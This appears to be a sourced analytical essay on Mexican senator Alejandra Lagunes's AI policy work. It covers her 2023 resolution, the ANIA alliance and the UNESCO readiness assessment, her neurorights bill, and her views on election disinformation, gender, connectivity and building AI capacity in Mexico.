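# Alejandra Lagunes on AI: ethics, risk, inclusion and governance

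## Alejandra Lagunes and her part in Mexico's AI debate

Alejandra Lagunes Soto Ruíz is a politician in Mexico's Green party, the Partido Verde Ecologista de México (PVEM). She ran the federal government's digital strategy under President Enrique Peña Nieto and sat in the Senate from 2018 to 2024. Since 2023 she has led the Alianza Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial (ANIA), a group of companies, universities, public bodies and civil organisations that wants Mexico to have an AI policy. Mexico had no AI law when she took up the subject. She has argued in speeches, bills and forums that the country should regulate AI on the basis of ethics and human rights, include women and people without internet access, and develop some of the technology itself, all without stifling innovation.

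She came to AI from communications and the internet business. A biography published during her time in government by ECLAC, the UN's economic commission for Latin America and the Caribbean, lists more than ten years at companies such as Yahoo, MSN, Google and Televisa Interactive Media. She then coordinated the digital side of several election campaigns, including Peña Nieto's. During the 2012 presidential transition she coordinated an e-government programme, which led to a new unit in the president's office, the Coordination of the National Digital Strategy, which she headed. The strategy, published in November 2013, had five aims: government reform, the digital economy, education, health and public safety. AI was not a separate aim. The best-known product of those years is gob.mx, the single website for federal services.

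In July 2018 she won a seat in the Senate. Punto por Punto's list of incoming senators (2018) has her under proportional representation, meaning that she entered from her party's list rather than by winning a state. The same list gives the PVEM seven of the 128 seats. Her term covered two legislatures, the second of which closed on 31 August 2024, according to the encyclopedia entry *LXV Legislature of the Mexican Congress*, and the end date of her seat is inferred from that calendar. Two later pages are out of date in still calling her a senator. One is Navarro's *Código y Consciencias*, a law-review post of February 2025, and the other is the M360 Series conference listing *Alejandra Lagunes* (2025), which gives her the title next to ANIA's name for a keynote session on 28 May 2025. ANIA has been her platform since September 2024.

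### The 2018 strategy

Mexico's first AI strategy appeared in March 2018, after Lagunes had left her post as the government's digital coordinator, which she had held for most of that presidency. A political column, El Universal's *“Fake polls” war* (2017), reported in the last days of December 2017 that she had resigned to join the presidential campaign of José Antonio Meade, whom her party backed in coalition. The column relies on unnamed sources and is weak evidence on its own. But a UN workshop programme, ITU's *Artificial Intelligence and Blockchain* (2018), lists Yolanda Martínez as National Digital Strategy Coordinator on 19 March 2018, two days before the report behind the strategy came out. Martínez said in GovInsider's *Yolanda Martinez, National Digital Strategy Coordinator, MexicoDigital, Mexico* (2018) that she held the post until 30 November of that year. Some of the groundwork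 was probably done under Lagunes, since she left less than three months before the report came out.

Two consultancies, Oxford Insights and C Minds, wrote the report, which the British embassy commissioned in cooperation with the Mexican government. According to a bill by Ignacio Loyola, a deputy of the conservative PAN, its recommendations fell into five areas: government and public services; data and digital infrastructure; research and development; skills and education; and ethics and regulation (Loyola, 2023). Enrique Zapata, then director general of open data, presented the government's strategy based on the report. On 30 April 2018, seven months before the government changed, an inter-ministerial commission approved an AI subcommittee that was meant to carry the work into the next administration.

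### The resolution of May 2023

Five years later, in *Proposición con punto de acuerdo*, Lagunes Soto Ruíz (2023) called on two government bodies to report on the state of the 2018 strategy and, where needed, to update it. One of them was the digital strategy office she had once run. A *punto de acuerdo* is a non-binding request. She filed this one on 30 May 2023 with the Permanent Commission, the smaller body that sits while Congress is in recess. The text is the proposal as filed, so it does not show whether the commission adopted it or the government answered.

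Lagunes complains that Mexico's pioneering AI studies and strategies had "not translated into a cross-cutting public policy" for responsible use. Her description of Mexico as a pioneer needs some caution, because it repeats the government's praise of its own work. The resolution says Mexico was among the first ten countries with clear actions on AI, a claim Loyola traces to Zapata, the official who launched the strategy.

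The second half has held up better. Slides from 2025 by Secihti, the federal science ministry, state that Mexico launched Latin America's first AI strategy in 2018 and has no national AI strategy now. They put the country's institutions for AI at 2.8 points out of 100. This is a later government agreeing with her, though not quite an independent witness: for the missing strategy the slides cite UNESCO's 2024 assessment of Mexico, and that assessment, on the website of ONU México, thanks Lagunes and the ANIA team for their part in it. (The slides also use the letters ANIA for a national agenda that somebody proposed in 2020. The alliance dates from 2023.)

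More than two of the resolution's seven pages cover *GPTs are GPTs*, a study of language models and jobs that Tyna Eloundou and three colleagues released in March 2023. For the study, people and the model GPT-4 judged whether a language model could substantially speed up the tasks that make up each US occupation. Its main estimate was that about 80% of US workers could have at least a tenth of their tasks affected, and about 19% at least half. Better-paid jobs tended to be more exposed. Exposure also tended to be higher in jobs that depend on programming and writing, and lower in those that depend on science and critical thinking.

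Lagunes used these numbers to show why the government should care about a strategy it had let lapse. They are a fair reason for urgency but weak evidence about Mexico, because they describe the American workforce and the resolution doesn't adjust them. The study found that information-processing industries are highly exposed, while farming, mining and manufacturing are much less so. Mexico has a larger share of its workers on farms and in factories than the United States, which suggests a lower figure. Exposure also doesn't mean a lost job, and the resolution rightly notes that social, economic and regulatory factors will shape the actual effect on work. However, in a passage about privacy, it also gives a figure of up to 49% of workers who could have half or more of their tasks exposed, without explaining how this fits with the 19% given elsewhere. The two figures probably come from different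 ways of counting tasks that need extra software built around the model.

The resolution's list of Mexican progress since 2018 is not a reliable guide to the law. It dates the federal data-protection law for private companies to 2020, but its own footnote gives the correct year, 2010. It credits a 2019 law on "citizen trust" with creating a national committee on ethics and emerging technologies, but the footnote again gives a different year. The footnote for the 2021 "National Artificial Intelligence Laboratory" refers to a Microsoft laboratory at the national university, UNAM. These discrepancies don't affect the request itself, which relied only on the fact that a strategy had existed and had no visible successor. However, claims in her Senate papers about what Mexican law already provides need to be checked against the law.

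### The alliance and its working tables

Lagunes was already working on AI through the alliance ANIA when she filed the resolution. The Senate's science and technology committee held its first discussion of AI on 15 March 2023, and ANIA launched in the Senate on 20 April. The resolution quotes the alliance's stated aim of recognising and strengthening Mexico's AI "ecosystem" and keeping an open dialogue on the technology and its effects.

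Her fullest account of why ANIA exists comes from a speech of 15 August 2024. It is printed verbatim in *Memorias del Concurso Premios IA en Gobierno 2024*, a record of a prize for AI in government from Mexico's telecommunications regulator, the IFT. She said that ChatGPT had made AI easy for the general public to grasp from November 2022, that governments everywhere began to meet about it during 2023, and that Mexico could not be left behind in that discussion. So academia, civil society, private companies, autonomous public bodies, international organisations and governments met to discuss what the country wanted from the technology. She wanted documents ready for the new government and legislature due in the autumn of 2024. ANIA produced a proposed national agenda for 2024–2030, which she called a strategy in the speech, and an assessment of the country's readiness for AI, made with UNESCO.

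According to *Inteligencia artificial responsable*, a report by Tec de Monterrey, a private university that belongs to the alliance, ANIA's second national meeting was attended by people from Cisco, HP, Huawei, IBM, Intel and Meta, as well as from UNAM, the Tec, the Universidad Iberoamericana and the national association of universities. The university confirms only its own membership, so the other organizations may not be members. The report lists four lines of work: expert working tables, public webinars and workshops, the collection of use cases, and international cooperation aimed at forming a regional bloc.

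The working tables were six expert sessions that Lagunes and ANIA held in the Senate in late 2023 on what an AI law should contain. The fourth covered gender, inclusion and social responsibility, and another covered innovation and industry. Lagunes convened the sessions, where invited specialists and officials gave their views. At one session, a commissioner of the federal competition authority said Mexico could not write its rules in isolation from other countries'. The news site Vocero reported that specialists at the industry session said regulation would not hold back innovation. At the end, Lagunes presented conclusions from all six sessions under three headings, which Vocero gives as ethics, human rights and innovation. The OECD's *Alianza Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial*, an entry in its database of AI policies, adds an idea from the alliance's working groups, a supervised "sandbox"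 in which developers can try out a system before the full rules apply to it.

Lagunes prepared a text that the next government might adopt because she had little other way to act on AI as a senator. There was no AI statute to enforce or amend, and it was unsettled whether the federal Congress could pass a general one, so she also sought a change to Article 73 of the constitution. Her party was small. The executive had let its own AI strategy lapse, and she could only use a resolution to ask about it. In the August 2024 speech, she said openly that AI belonged in the National Development Plan, which sets each government's priorities, because policies in the plan gain political priority and a budget.

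This approach has merit, because a document backed by universities, companies and UNESCO is more likely to survive a change of government than one senator's bill, and ANIA did outlast her seat. But a forum cannot oblige anyone to do anything. The convenor also decides whom to invite and how to summarize what they said, and several of the participating firms sell the systems that a law would cover. "Multi-sector" support is therefore weaker evidence of public agreement than it sounds, though the firms' presence does not make the proposals wrong.

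ANIA also did some work that needed no law, such as running the prize at which Lagunes spoke. Its partners were the regulator, the public-sector technology group u-GOB and ALAI, a Latin American internet association. The organisers invited 81 public institutions, 30 registered, and Lagunes was one of ten judges. The winners included a tool from a Supreme Court justice's office that makes rulings easier for the public to follow. The judges relied on the applicants' own documents, so the prize shows what Mexican agencies were attempting with AI but provides little evidence of how well it worked.

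### Her statements, 2023 to 2026

Most of what Lagunes has said publicly about AI dates from 2023 and 2024. The main occasions are these:

- 20 April 2023: ANIA's launch in the Senate.
- 30 May 2023: the resolution on the 2018 strategy.
- 19 July 2023: she opens an ANIA webinar on ethics and AI, which Vocero reported.
- Early August 2023: she opens a Senate forum on a national diagnosis of AI, the subject of Vocero's *Analizan en el Senado modelo para regular Inteligencia Artificial* (2023).
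- September 2023: her bill to let Congress legislate on AI.
- October 2023: at a forum in the lower house she says that universal connectivity, digital and financial inclusion and education must come before regulation, according to a bulletin of the Cámara de Diputados.
- 28 November 2023: she calls for urgent attention to high-risk uses, as Vocero's *Plantean en el Senado atender impacto de inteligencia artificial en campañas políticas* (2023) relates.
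- 5 December 2023: the sixth working table, with a call to put AI in the next National Development Plan, in Vocero's *Proponen en el Senado incluir en PND del próximo gobierno estrategias* (2023).
- January 2024: she warns in the press that "regulating based on fear can halt innovation", a remark that Navarro quotes.
- 15 May 2024: ANIA presents its 2024–2030 Agenda in the Senate.
- July 2024: her bill on neurorights, which Mexico Business News reported as under review in the Senate.
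- 15 August 2024: the speech at the government AI prize.
- 28 May 2025: the M360 keynote session, on AI, investment and industry connectivity.

The 2025 entry gives only a title and a time, so it shows that she was still on the programme as ANIA's representative but not what her views were by then. The record has no statement from 2026. Her recorded positions predate both the government that took office in October 2024 and AI systems far stronger than those of 2023, so they don't show what she now thinks of either.

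The Senate documents are the most reliable source for what she formally proposed, since they carry her name and a date, but they are less reliable on background facts, as the resolution shows. She explains herself at length in the August 2024 transcript and in one long English-language interview. Press reports of the forums are more numerous but need more care. They usually give only a sentence or two from each speaker, and readers can easily mistake another participant's view for hers because her name is in the first paragraph. For example, Vocero reported from the industry table that Mexico was in a fragile position on AI because it lacked knowledge, regulation and investment. The report attributes that view to "legislators and specialists" at a session Lagunes had convened, not to Lagunes herself.

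## Ethics, human rights and risk, and the link to UNESCO

Lagunes's core position is that ethics should be part of everything a government does about AI. At an online forum in mid-2023, she called ethics a cross-cutting point for regulation, strategies, public policies and bills, according to Vocero.

She gave the idea more structure in December 2023, when she presented conclusions from the six working tables. Vocero lists what she put under each of her three axes. Ethics covers responsibility in developing, using and applying AI, the integrity of data, and algorithmic transparency, meaning people can find out how a system reaches its results. The purpose is fair treatment without discrimination, under human supervision. Human rights covers access for everyone; the protection of dignity, privacy and personal data; teacher training; indigenous languages and cultures; neurorights; sustainable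 development; and women's participation. The third axis, innovation, is mostly about money and political priority.

Few people would object to anything on this list because it names aims without specifying who has to do what. That also limits its use as a guide to law. For example, "human supervision" could mean an official who approves every decision to refuse a benefit, or one who skims a monthly summary of thousands of such decisions.

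Jorge Enrique Linares, a researcher who spoke at her July 2023 webinar, defended starting with principles. According to Vocero, he thinks ethical norms can work without legal penalties because social disapproval also leads people to regulate themselves. Social disapproval works where outsiders can see the misconduct, but someone whose application was rejected by a program may never learn that a program made the decision. So at least transparency probably has to be a legal duty.

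### The UNESCO Recommendation

Much of her vocabulary matches UNESCO's. The organisation's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence was adopted by 193 countries in 2021, including Mexico, which approved it on 23 November, well before ANIA existed. Gabriela Ramos, then UNESCO's head of social and human sciences, summarises it in her foreword to UNESCO's *México Evaluación del estadío de preparación de la inteligencia artificial* (2024). The Recommendation starts from values, chiefly human rights, human dignity and sustainability, and derives from them principles such as responsibility, transparency and privacy. It then sets out policy actions for governments in fields including data, education, work and the environment. These commitments are non-binding.

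| UNESCO Recommendation | Lagunes's statements |
|---|---|
| Human rights and human dignity | The second axis; protection of dignity |
| Sustainability | Sustainable development; regulation of AI's environmental impact |
| Responsibility | Responsibility in development, use and application |
| Transparency | Algorithmic transparency |
| Privacy | Privacy, personal data and "digital trust" |
| Fair and inclusive results | Non-discrimination, equal access, indigenous languages |
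| Policy actions by governments | Ethics in strategies, policies and bills |

Her call for human supervision also corresponds to the Recommendation's principle of human oversight. In effect, she was asking Mexico to act on a text it had already approved, which is a good argument against calling her agenda premature.

Ramos takes a sharper tone in the foreword, where she complains that two countries and about a dozen companies dominate the industry. She wants developers to put human rights ahead of profit and geopolitics. The conclusions that Vocero attributes to Lagunes contain no such pointed demand of companies, several of which took part in ANIA's meetings.

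### How Mexico's readiness assessment came about

In June 2023, ANIA asked UNESCO for technical support with a diagnosis of AI in Mexico that would identify what the country needed in policy, regulation and ethical standards. Lagunes announced the exercise at the mid-2023 forum as a way to learn "where we stand" and where to focus. In early August she opened a Senate forum on it, and Vocero reported then that more than 40 countries were using the same model.

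The readiness assessment, or RAM, measures how well prepared a country is to apply the Recommendation. It doesn't test any AI system. Assessors look at five dimensions: law and regulation, society and culture, science and education, the economy, and technical infrastructure. They compare the country's laws, institutions, statistics and international rankings with what the Recommendation calls for, and base their own recommendations on the gaps. In Mexico, an open call led to 18 discussion tables under six themes, with legislators, officials, academics, companies and civil organisations. More than 250 people and organisations contributed. The lead expert was Elena Estavillo, a former IFT commissioner who had also spoken at Lagunes's July webinar.

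Estavillo's role is another reason not to count the report as independent support for Lagunes, though many of its facts come from public laws and outside rankings and don't depend on ANIA.

### What UNESCO found on law and institutions

Besides lacking a strategy, Mexico had no AI regulator in 2024 and no clear division of responsibility among its authorities. The government's digital strategy for 2021–2024 did not cover AI, and the federal budget had no line for it. UNESCO also noted several AI bills filed in both chambers in 2023, few of which referred to guiding principles or high-level objectives. This supports Lagunes's complaint that ethics was missing from lawmaking.

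Mexico did have laws that applied to AI indirectly. The constitution and a federal statute prohibit discrimination, data-protection law covers personal data that AI systems use, and human rights treaties rank above ordinary federal laws. But UNESCO concluded that, without a national plan, Mexico lacked the mechanisms to put these principles into practice. It also pointed to poor access to justice for people on low incomes and for groups with a history of discrimination, who are among those most likely to need a remedy against an unfair AI system.

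Rankings give a rough idea of the decline. In the 2017 edition of the Government AI Readiness Index, by Oxford Insights, Mexico came 22nd of 35 OECD countries. By 2023 all 13 countries that had ranked below it were ahead. A separate Latin American index gave Mexico 8.33 points out of 100 for strategy, against a regional average of 35.41. Mexico's technology sector was also weak. It scored 39.55 in the 2023 Oxford index, compared with 43.08 for government, so a new strategy or law would leave a good part of the gap in place.

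UNESCO was most positive about privacy and access to information. It credited INAI, the autonomous institute for transparency and data protection, and cited a ranking that put Mexico's access-to-information law second among 138 countries. INAI was already in difficulty in August 2023, when its president, Blanca Lilia Ibarra, asked senators at Lagunes's forum to restore the quorum it needed to keep working, as Vocero reported. This part of UNESCO's diagnosis is now out of date, because a constitutional reform in December 2024 ordered the abolition of INAI and the IFT, two of the bodies UNESCO had suggested Mexico could build on.

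### The risks she names

At the November 2023 working table, Lagunes singled out the environment, work and election campaigns as high-risk subjects. She also brought up biased government data. On other occasions, she spoke of machines that think and of a technology that might escape control.

She spoke most about elections. In November she warned that AI could distort the reality of candidates "for better or worse", Vocero reported. In January 2024 she was interviewed for *Latin America joins global AI regulations race as threats grow*, an article by Context, the Thomson Reuters Foundation's news service. She feared that AI-made disinformation could sway the 97 million Mexicans eligible to vote that June. She said the greatest challenge was "our inability to differentiate what is real from what is not". She proposed media literacy, with the media, electoral authorities and social platforms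 working together and fact-checkers helping citizens tell real from fake.

The interview includes no Mexican case of the harm. Lagunes said that parties had so far used the technology in a positive way, and the article's local example is a harmless "AI spokesperson" called iXóchitl, which the opposition candidate Xóchitl Gálvez had launched to reach younger voters. Claudia Sheinbaum later beat Gálvez by more than 30 percentage points, so fabricated clips are unlikely to have decided the presidency. They may still have misled people or affected closer local races.

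Media literacy was a sensible choice with the election only five months away. UNESCO found that the country had no legal mechanism for flagging, suspending or removing false information except on radio and television, where the existing mechanisms had not worked well. But media literacy is a poor fit for the problem she described. If people can't tell a real recording from a fake, teaching them to look harder will have a limited effect. Her proposal would then rely mostly on fact-checkers, who publish after a clip has spread, and on platforms, whose cooperation would be voluntary.

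Her figure for emissions is much weaker. In November 2023 she said that data centres doing AI would generate "one percent of emissions" within two or three years, or by about the end of 2026. Vocero gives no source for the number and doesn't specify whether it refers to the world or to Mexico. If she meant the world, the claim is very large, because Mexico produces only a little over 1% of global emissions. She also counted only data centres that do AI, and their share is hard to isolate because many facilities run AI alongside other work. Context, introducing its later reporting on data centres and water, describes AI's exact energy and water needs as "difficult to verify". There is a good case for making operators disclose their consumption even without her figure.

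Lagunes argued that the state would soon use AI to speed up its work and so needed rules on the quality of the data it feeds in. She said bias comes from both databases and the people who develop the systems. UNESCO's findings support her point about databases. Mexico recognises 68 indigenous languages, many with few speakers and very little presence online, so a system trained on available text will probably serve those speakers worse. But data quality is only part of the answer, because even a perfectly accurate record of past decisions will carry bias if officials treated some groups unfairly. Checking for that means testing a system's results for different groups, and UNESCO's general findings can't replace such a test in any particular agency.

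She said less about jobs at that session than about the other risks, at least in Vocero's account. UNESCO found that Mexico had no national strategy for adapting to rapid change in education and the labour market, and it recommended one that would include retraining. In the Context interview, Lagunes suggested teaching coding, English and maths from childhood and digital skills to older people. Coding offers uncertain protection, since the US study in her May 2023 resolution rated programming work as more exposed than most, but it may be worth teaching for other reasons.

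At the webinar on 19 July 2023, Lagunes said that machines can already assess human intelligence, and asked what decisions they would make in the near future if they started to think as people do. According to Vocero, she concluded that there should be a halt in order to build ethics into the technology's development. Vocero's report does not explain who would halt what, or for how long. By January 2024 she was warning against regulation based on fear.

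Two weeks after the webinar, Lagunes came closer to the subject of catastrophic risk at the Senate forum. She said that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had spoken of threats that may be hard to control, and that AI's creators say it could end society as we know it. She added that it could also solve great problems humanity has failed to solve. Vocero presents her as relaying other people's warnings, and she did not say how likely she thought such an outcome was. Senator Héctor Vasconcelos, not Lagunes, used the phrase "a danger to the continuity of civilisation" at the same forum. Human supervision is the only item in her three axes that bears directly on loss of control, and she did not define it. A country could adopt all her proposals on elections, data and jobs and still be no better prepared for an AI system that its operators can't stop.

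### The neurorights bill

Brain data is the only area where Lagunes turned her principles into a full set of legal duties. In the 200-page *Ley General de Neuroderechos y Neurotecnologías* (Lagunes Soto Ruíz, 2024), she proposed a new general law and changes to more than twenty existing ones. She reports that more than 20 experts helped write it over 20 sessions. They included INAI officials, lawyers and Karen Herrera-Ferrá, who founded the Mexican neuroethics association.

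The bill is about neurotechnology, meaning devices and methods that record or alter nervous system activity. Some are implants. Others work from outside the body, such as brain scanners and headsets that turn neural signals into computer commands, often using AI. Lagunes accepts that the technology has improved the lives of people with conditions such as Parkinson's disease and depression. But she fears that companies or governments could collect information about a person's identity and emotional state, exploit biases in how people think, and trigger behaviour or emotions without consent.

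A court case supports the concern about privacy. In August 2023, Chile's Supreme Court ordered Emotiv to delete the brain data it had collected from a user of its Insight headset. Chile had amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and the information derived from it. On manipulation, the bill relies mainly on expert warnings about what could happen, which justify some precaution but give little idea of how close the danger is.

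Lagunes took her list of rights from several sources, mainly a 2021 article by Rafael Yuste, Jared Genser and Stephanie Herrmann. They proposed five rights: mental privacy, free will, personal identity, fair access to cognitive enhancement, and protection from algorithmic bias. A 2022 model law for Latin America and the Caribbean extended the list. She also cites principles from the Organization of American States, UNESCO's work on bioethics, and the American Convention on Human Rights, which already prohibits arbitrary interference in private life.

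The main objection to neurorights in legal scholarship is that privacy, freedom of thought and personal integrity already cover the brain, and that adding new rights brings confusion and may weaken the old ones by implying that they fell short. Yuste and his co-authors reply that existing national and international law doesn't fully protect people against technology that intervenes in mental processes. Both sides can cite the Chilean ruling, since it followed a special constitutional amendment but ordered the deletion of personal data, which is a familiar remedy. The objection applies more to the Mexican bill's title than to its contents. Most of the bill's articles apply known rules on consent, privacy and discrimination to a new kind of device, and such rules would be useful whether or not anyone calls them neurorights.

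Article 23 classes neural data as sensitive personal data, and the bill would add them to the sensitive categories in Mexico's two data-protection laws, alongside health and genetic information. Anyone collecting a person's neural data would need that person's written consent, which could be withdrawn, and would have to disclose the risks and say when long-term effects are unknown. People could ask for their data to be deleted, but an authority could refuse on public-interest grounds. The bill prohibits automated decisions based on profiles of someone's neural data. It also requires encryption and, within 72 hours of confirming a breach, notice to the authorities and the people affected.

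Makers and operators would have to manage risks, submit to audits and obtain a certificate, without which nobody could sell or use the product in Mexico. Where a device uses AI, they would also have to check the algorithms regularly for discriminatory bias and explain the algorithms and data sources to a new Commission on Neuroethics and Neurolaw. These duties are much more specific than the three axes. For "algorithmic transparency", for instance, they specify who must disclose information and to whom.

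The commission is a weak point, however, because it would answer to the federal executive while authorising and monitoring the use of neurotechnology by the police and the armed forces. The government would be supervising itself where coercion is most likely.

The draft adds these main offences to the federal penal code:

- Intervening directly in someone's brain or mind without consent and causing harm: six to ten years in prison.
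- Measuring neurophysiological data and inferring mental states from them without consent: three to five years.
- Damaging a neural prosthesis in order to attack or injure someone: three to five years.
- Manipulating someone's brain or mental activity to produce thoughts, emotions or conduct foreign to their personality, to their detriment: seven to twelve years, and a third more if the aim is to harm others.

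Sentences rise by half if, for example, the offender is a public servant or the victim is a child. Article 348 also makes it a crime to suppress or implant memories for illicit ends, but sets no penalty.

The bill also has more serious drafting problems. Article 10 defines neurotechnology as anything that assesses or modifies the anatomy or physiology "of any person or animal", without the limit to the nervous system that appears in the explanatory part. Read literally, this includes thermometers, which would then need a certificate from the commission. The definition of neural data is also wide. It covers information on mental activity obtained "directly or indirectly" by any technology, and the bill counts behaviour as mental activity. An app that guesses a user's mood from how they type could therefore be covered. Some people would welcome that, but a law with prison terms should be clear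 about whether it applies to such apps.

Lagunes Soto Ruíz filed the bill with the Permanent Commission in July 2024, shortly before her term and the legislature ended. Mexico Business News reported that month that the Senate was reviewing it. The bill relied on a power to legislate on neurorights that she and senators from several parties had proposed adding to the constitution in September 2023. Anyone reviving the bill would have to rewrite parts of it, because it gives a seat on the new commission to INAI, which has since been abolished.

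## Women, the digital divide and technological sovereignty

Lagunes wants more women to build AI, more Mexicans to be able to use it, and Mexico to produce some of its own instead of buying it all abroad. All three aims depend on education and on money, which she hoped the next government would commit through its National Development Plan.

### Women who build AI

According to Vocero, Lagunes said at the November 2023 session on gender and inclusion that very few women develop and program algorithms. Vocero also reported that she proposed encouraging women to study AI and take STEM degrees when she presented the working groups' conclusions. That same month, ANIA and an industry chamber held an AI training workshop for women.

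Women made up only 32% of Mexico's STEM graduates in 2023, according to UNESCO, and part of the gap opens well before university. In the 2018 round of PISA, the OECD's test of 15-year-olds, 27% of girls who did very well in maths or science expected to work in science or engineering at 30, compared with 43% of boys who did equally well. These girls already had the ability, so encouragement could plausibly make a difference.

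But a degree doesn't guarantee that women will stay in the profession. According to Gobierno de México's *Plan Nacional de Desarrollo 2025-2030* (2025), Mexican women do 39.7 hours of unpaid housework and care a week, against 15.2 for men. In 2024, 45.9% of women were in the labour force, compared with 77% of men. Lagunes's proposal deals with what women study but leaves out much of what happens to them afterwards.

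Her statement about who programs algorithms is harder to check for Mexico, because technology companies there have no duty to publish figures on staff diversity and the constitution's gender-parity rule doesn't extend to private firms. Global data are consistent with her statement. In *La IA amenaza más a las programadoras junior*, an article for the business magazine Expansión, Guarneros Olmos (2026) reports that women make up about 30% of the world's AI workforce, according to the International Labour Organization (ILO).

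One reason for wanting more women in AI is fairness. AI jobs bring income and influence, and girls who are good at maths shouldn't miss out on them because of what they or others expect of girls. This argument holds even if having more women in the field makes no difference to the software.

The other reason to bring more women into AI is that mixed teams would build less biased systems. Lagunes came close to this claim when she blamed bias partly on the people who develop AI. Gabriela Ramos makes it more directly in her foreword to the UNESCO assessment, warning that teams without diversity can harm groups that are already vulnerable, but she cites no study. The idea is plausible, since a woman on the team may be quicker to ask whether a medical tool works equally well for female patients. But if she has the same skewed data and the same deadline as her male colleagues, she will probably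 build much the same system. An engineer from Mexico City also won't know how a program treats a farmer in Chiapas just because she is a woman. It would be safer to argue for more women on grounds of fairness, and to deal with bias by testing how systems affect different groups.

Guarneros Olmos reports newer ILO figures showing that 29% of occupations dominated by women are exposed to generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code), compared with 16% of those dominated by men. The article's summary limits these figures to technology jobs, but its text does not, and the wider reading seems more likely. The headline claim that junior women programmers face three times the risk of men doesn't follow from these percentages, since 29 is less than twice 16. As with the US figures in Lagunes's 2023 resolution, exposure doesn't mean a lost job.

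One reason given for the gap is the scarcity of women in STEM, which supports Lagunes. However, Úrsula Quijano, who directs the training organisation Laboratoria in Mexico, told Expansión that AI now does the routine coding and design work that beginners used to learn on. If she is right, a campaign that sends young women into programming may do so just as entry-level jobs disappear. It would then need to include work placements and more advanced skills as well as more degree places.

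### Internet access

Lagunes called for universal connectivity at the lower-house forum in October 2023. Mexico's constitution already requires the state to pursue universal digital inclusion, with yearly and six-year targets, so she was asking the state to meet an existing duty.

The household survey that UNESCO cites found that 78.6% of people aged six and over in Mexico, or 93.1 million, used the internet in 2022. The share was 83.8% in urban areas and 62.3% in rural areas. That gap of 21.5 points was down from 28 points in 2019.

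Building more masts would help only some of the people who are offline. At the end of 2022, about 93% of the population lived within reach of at least a 3G mobile signal. Even if everybody without a signal was offline, roughly two-thirds of the people who didn't use the internet had one, though the two figures cover slightly different populations. For them the obstacle was more likely to be the price, the lack of a suitable device, a poor connection or not knowing how to use the internet. Income plays a part. Households headed by a single mother spend 15% less on mobile broadband than other households.

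This is a good argument for another of Lagunes's proposals, made in the interview with Context, to teach older people digital skills. México Conectado, a programme from 2013, when she was running the president's digital strategy, trained more than 500,000 people in digital skills at 32 centres. More recently, the IFT offered digital literacy courses to older adults, among others, before the 2024 reform ordered its abolition. UNESCO found no national programme for digital skills.

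The gender gap in access also depends on how strictly one defines access. In the 2022 survey, women were only about one point behind men in internet use. But an index from The Economist with a stricter definition of access showed a gap of 20.8 points, and only 21% of women used the internet at work, 11 points below the figure for men. A target of getting everyone online at least occasionally would miss most of this difference.

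### Schools and teachers

Lagunes would start with children. Besides lessons in coding, English and maths from an early age, she wanted teacher training and an education model that keeps up with technology. The schools were a long way from ready for this. UNESCO gives these figures for 2021:

| Level | Schools with internet for teaching | Schools with computers for teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Primary | 30% | 47% |
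| Lower secondary | 55% | 84% |
| Upper secondary | 44% | 70% |

Coding from childhood would therefore begin at the level with the least equipment. If it started everywhere at once, children in connected schools, who need it least, would gain most. The maths part of her proposal is easier to defend because maths requires no device and won't go out of date. It is also a subject in which Mexico has made little progress, with PISA results in 2022 similar to those of 2003 and 2006.

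The other pieces depend on teacher training. The education ministry has offered teachers courses in digital skills and AI, but UNESCO found no evaluation of the government's digital education policy, so nobody can say whether the policy has changed what happens in class.

### Indigenous languages

Lagunes's conclusions included a call for public policies to preserve indigenous languages and cultures where AI is applied. This is difficult in practice because speakers rarely use their own languages online, according to UNESCO, so little material is available there. Some projects have tried to help. The national institute for indigenous languages worked with Google on Woolaroo, an app that includes Maya and Tepehua. Students at the Universidad de Chapingo made Miyotl, a learning app that its designers hope will lead to automatic translation.

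Public efforts have mostly aimed at helping speakers deal with the authorities, and much less at producing content in their languages. Better translation would help someone who needs a doctor or a court, but it may not preserve a language, which depends more on whether children learn it and have reasons to speak it.

UNESCO also warns that AI companies could exploit indigenous art and languages without benefiting the peoples they belong to. Collecting more data, the obvious remedy for poor systems, increases this risk. Lagunes's short proposal does not settle who should own the data or who may refuse to hand it over. The 2025 National Development Plan does include a strategy for protecting indigenous peoples' collective intellectual property, but does not apply it to AI.

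### The "greatest equaliser"

In the same interview with Context, Lagunes said AI "can be the world's greatest equaliser" and spoke of levelling the ground between the Global South and the large technology developers of the North.

This argument has some merit, because a person can use a very advanced system through a phone without owning any of the machinery behind it. Good advice on a contract or an illness is worth most to people who have no lawyer or doctor nearby, so cheap AI could help them more than it helps the rich.

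But estimates suggest that the early gains will go elsewhere. Martínez-Del Campo, Niño-Mendoza and Moreno-Brid (2026), in *Inteligencia artificial y desarrollo en economías emergentes*, cite World Bank and ILO estimates that generative AI could affect between 26% and 38% of jobs in Latin America. It could raise productivity in 8% to 14% of jobs, especially in cities and higher-income areas, while 2% to 5% risk full automation. These forecasts date from 2024, and AI has improved a great deal since. The pattern still makes sense, because people with office jobs and good internet connections are in the best position to use the tools.

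The odds look worse between countries. Martínez-Del Campo and colleagues report that only 32 countries have the large data centres that AI needs, and that American and Chinese companies run more than 90% of the data centres that other organisations use for AI. Users as well as owners benefit from a technology, so Ramos goes too far in arguing in the UNESCO foreword that such concentration can only lead to more unequal results. Still, Lagunes's hope is best understood as something that policy might bring about, and her calls for connectivity and training suggest that she doesn't expect it to happen unaided.

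### From consumers to developers

Lagunes told Context that she wanted an AI strategy "that will take us from consumers to developers". Under it, Mexican software engineers would build tools for local needs such as healthcare and public safety. She also saw "great opportunity in developing microchips" and the platforms that AI requires. In December 2023, she had already called on the next government and private companies to invest in the sector, Vocero reported.

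This argument is often described as one for technological sovereignty, a country's ability to build and govern key technology itself. Lagunes doesn't use the word "sovereignty" in the Context interview, and Vocero doesn't attribute it to her in its accounts of the two working tables and the conclusions. She describes an industrial policy there, with jobs, products and a better place in the market.

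Mexico does have some technical capacity to build on. According to the UNESCO assessment, it had about 361,000 software and multimedia developers and analysts in 2023. Mexico and Brazil together held 95% of Latin America's AI patents, and high-technology goods made up 14.2% of Mexican exports, the ninth-highest share in the world. However, export figures show little about who designed the goods, and assembling foreign electronics doesn't make Mexico a developer in Lagunes's sense.

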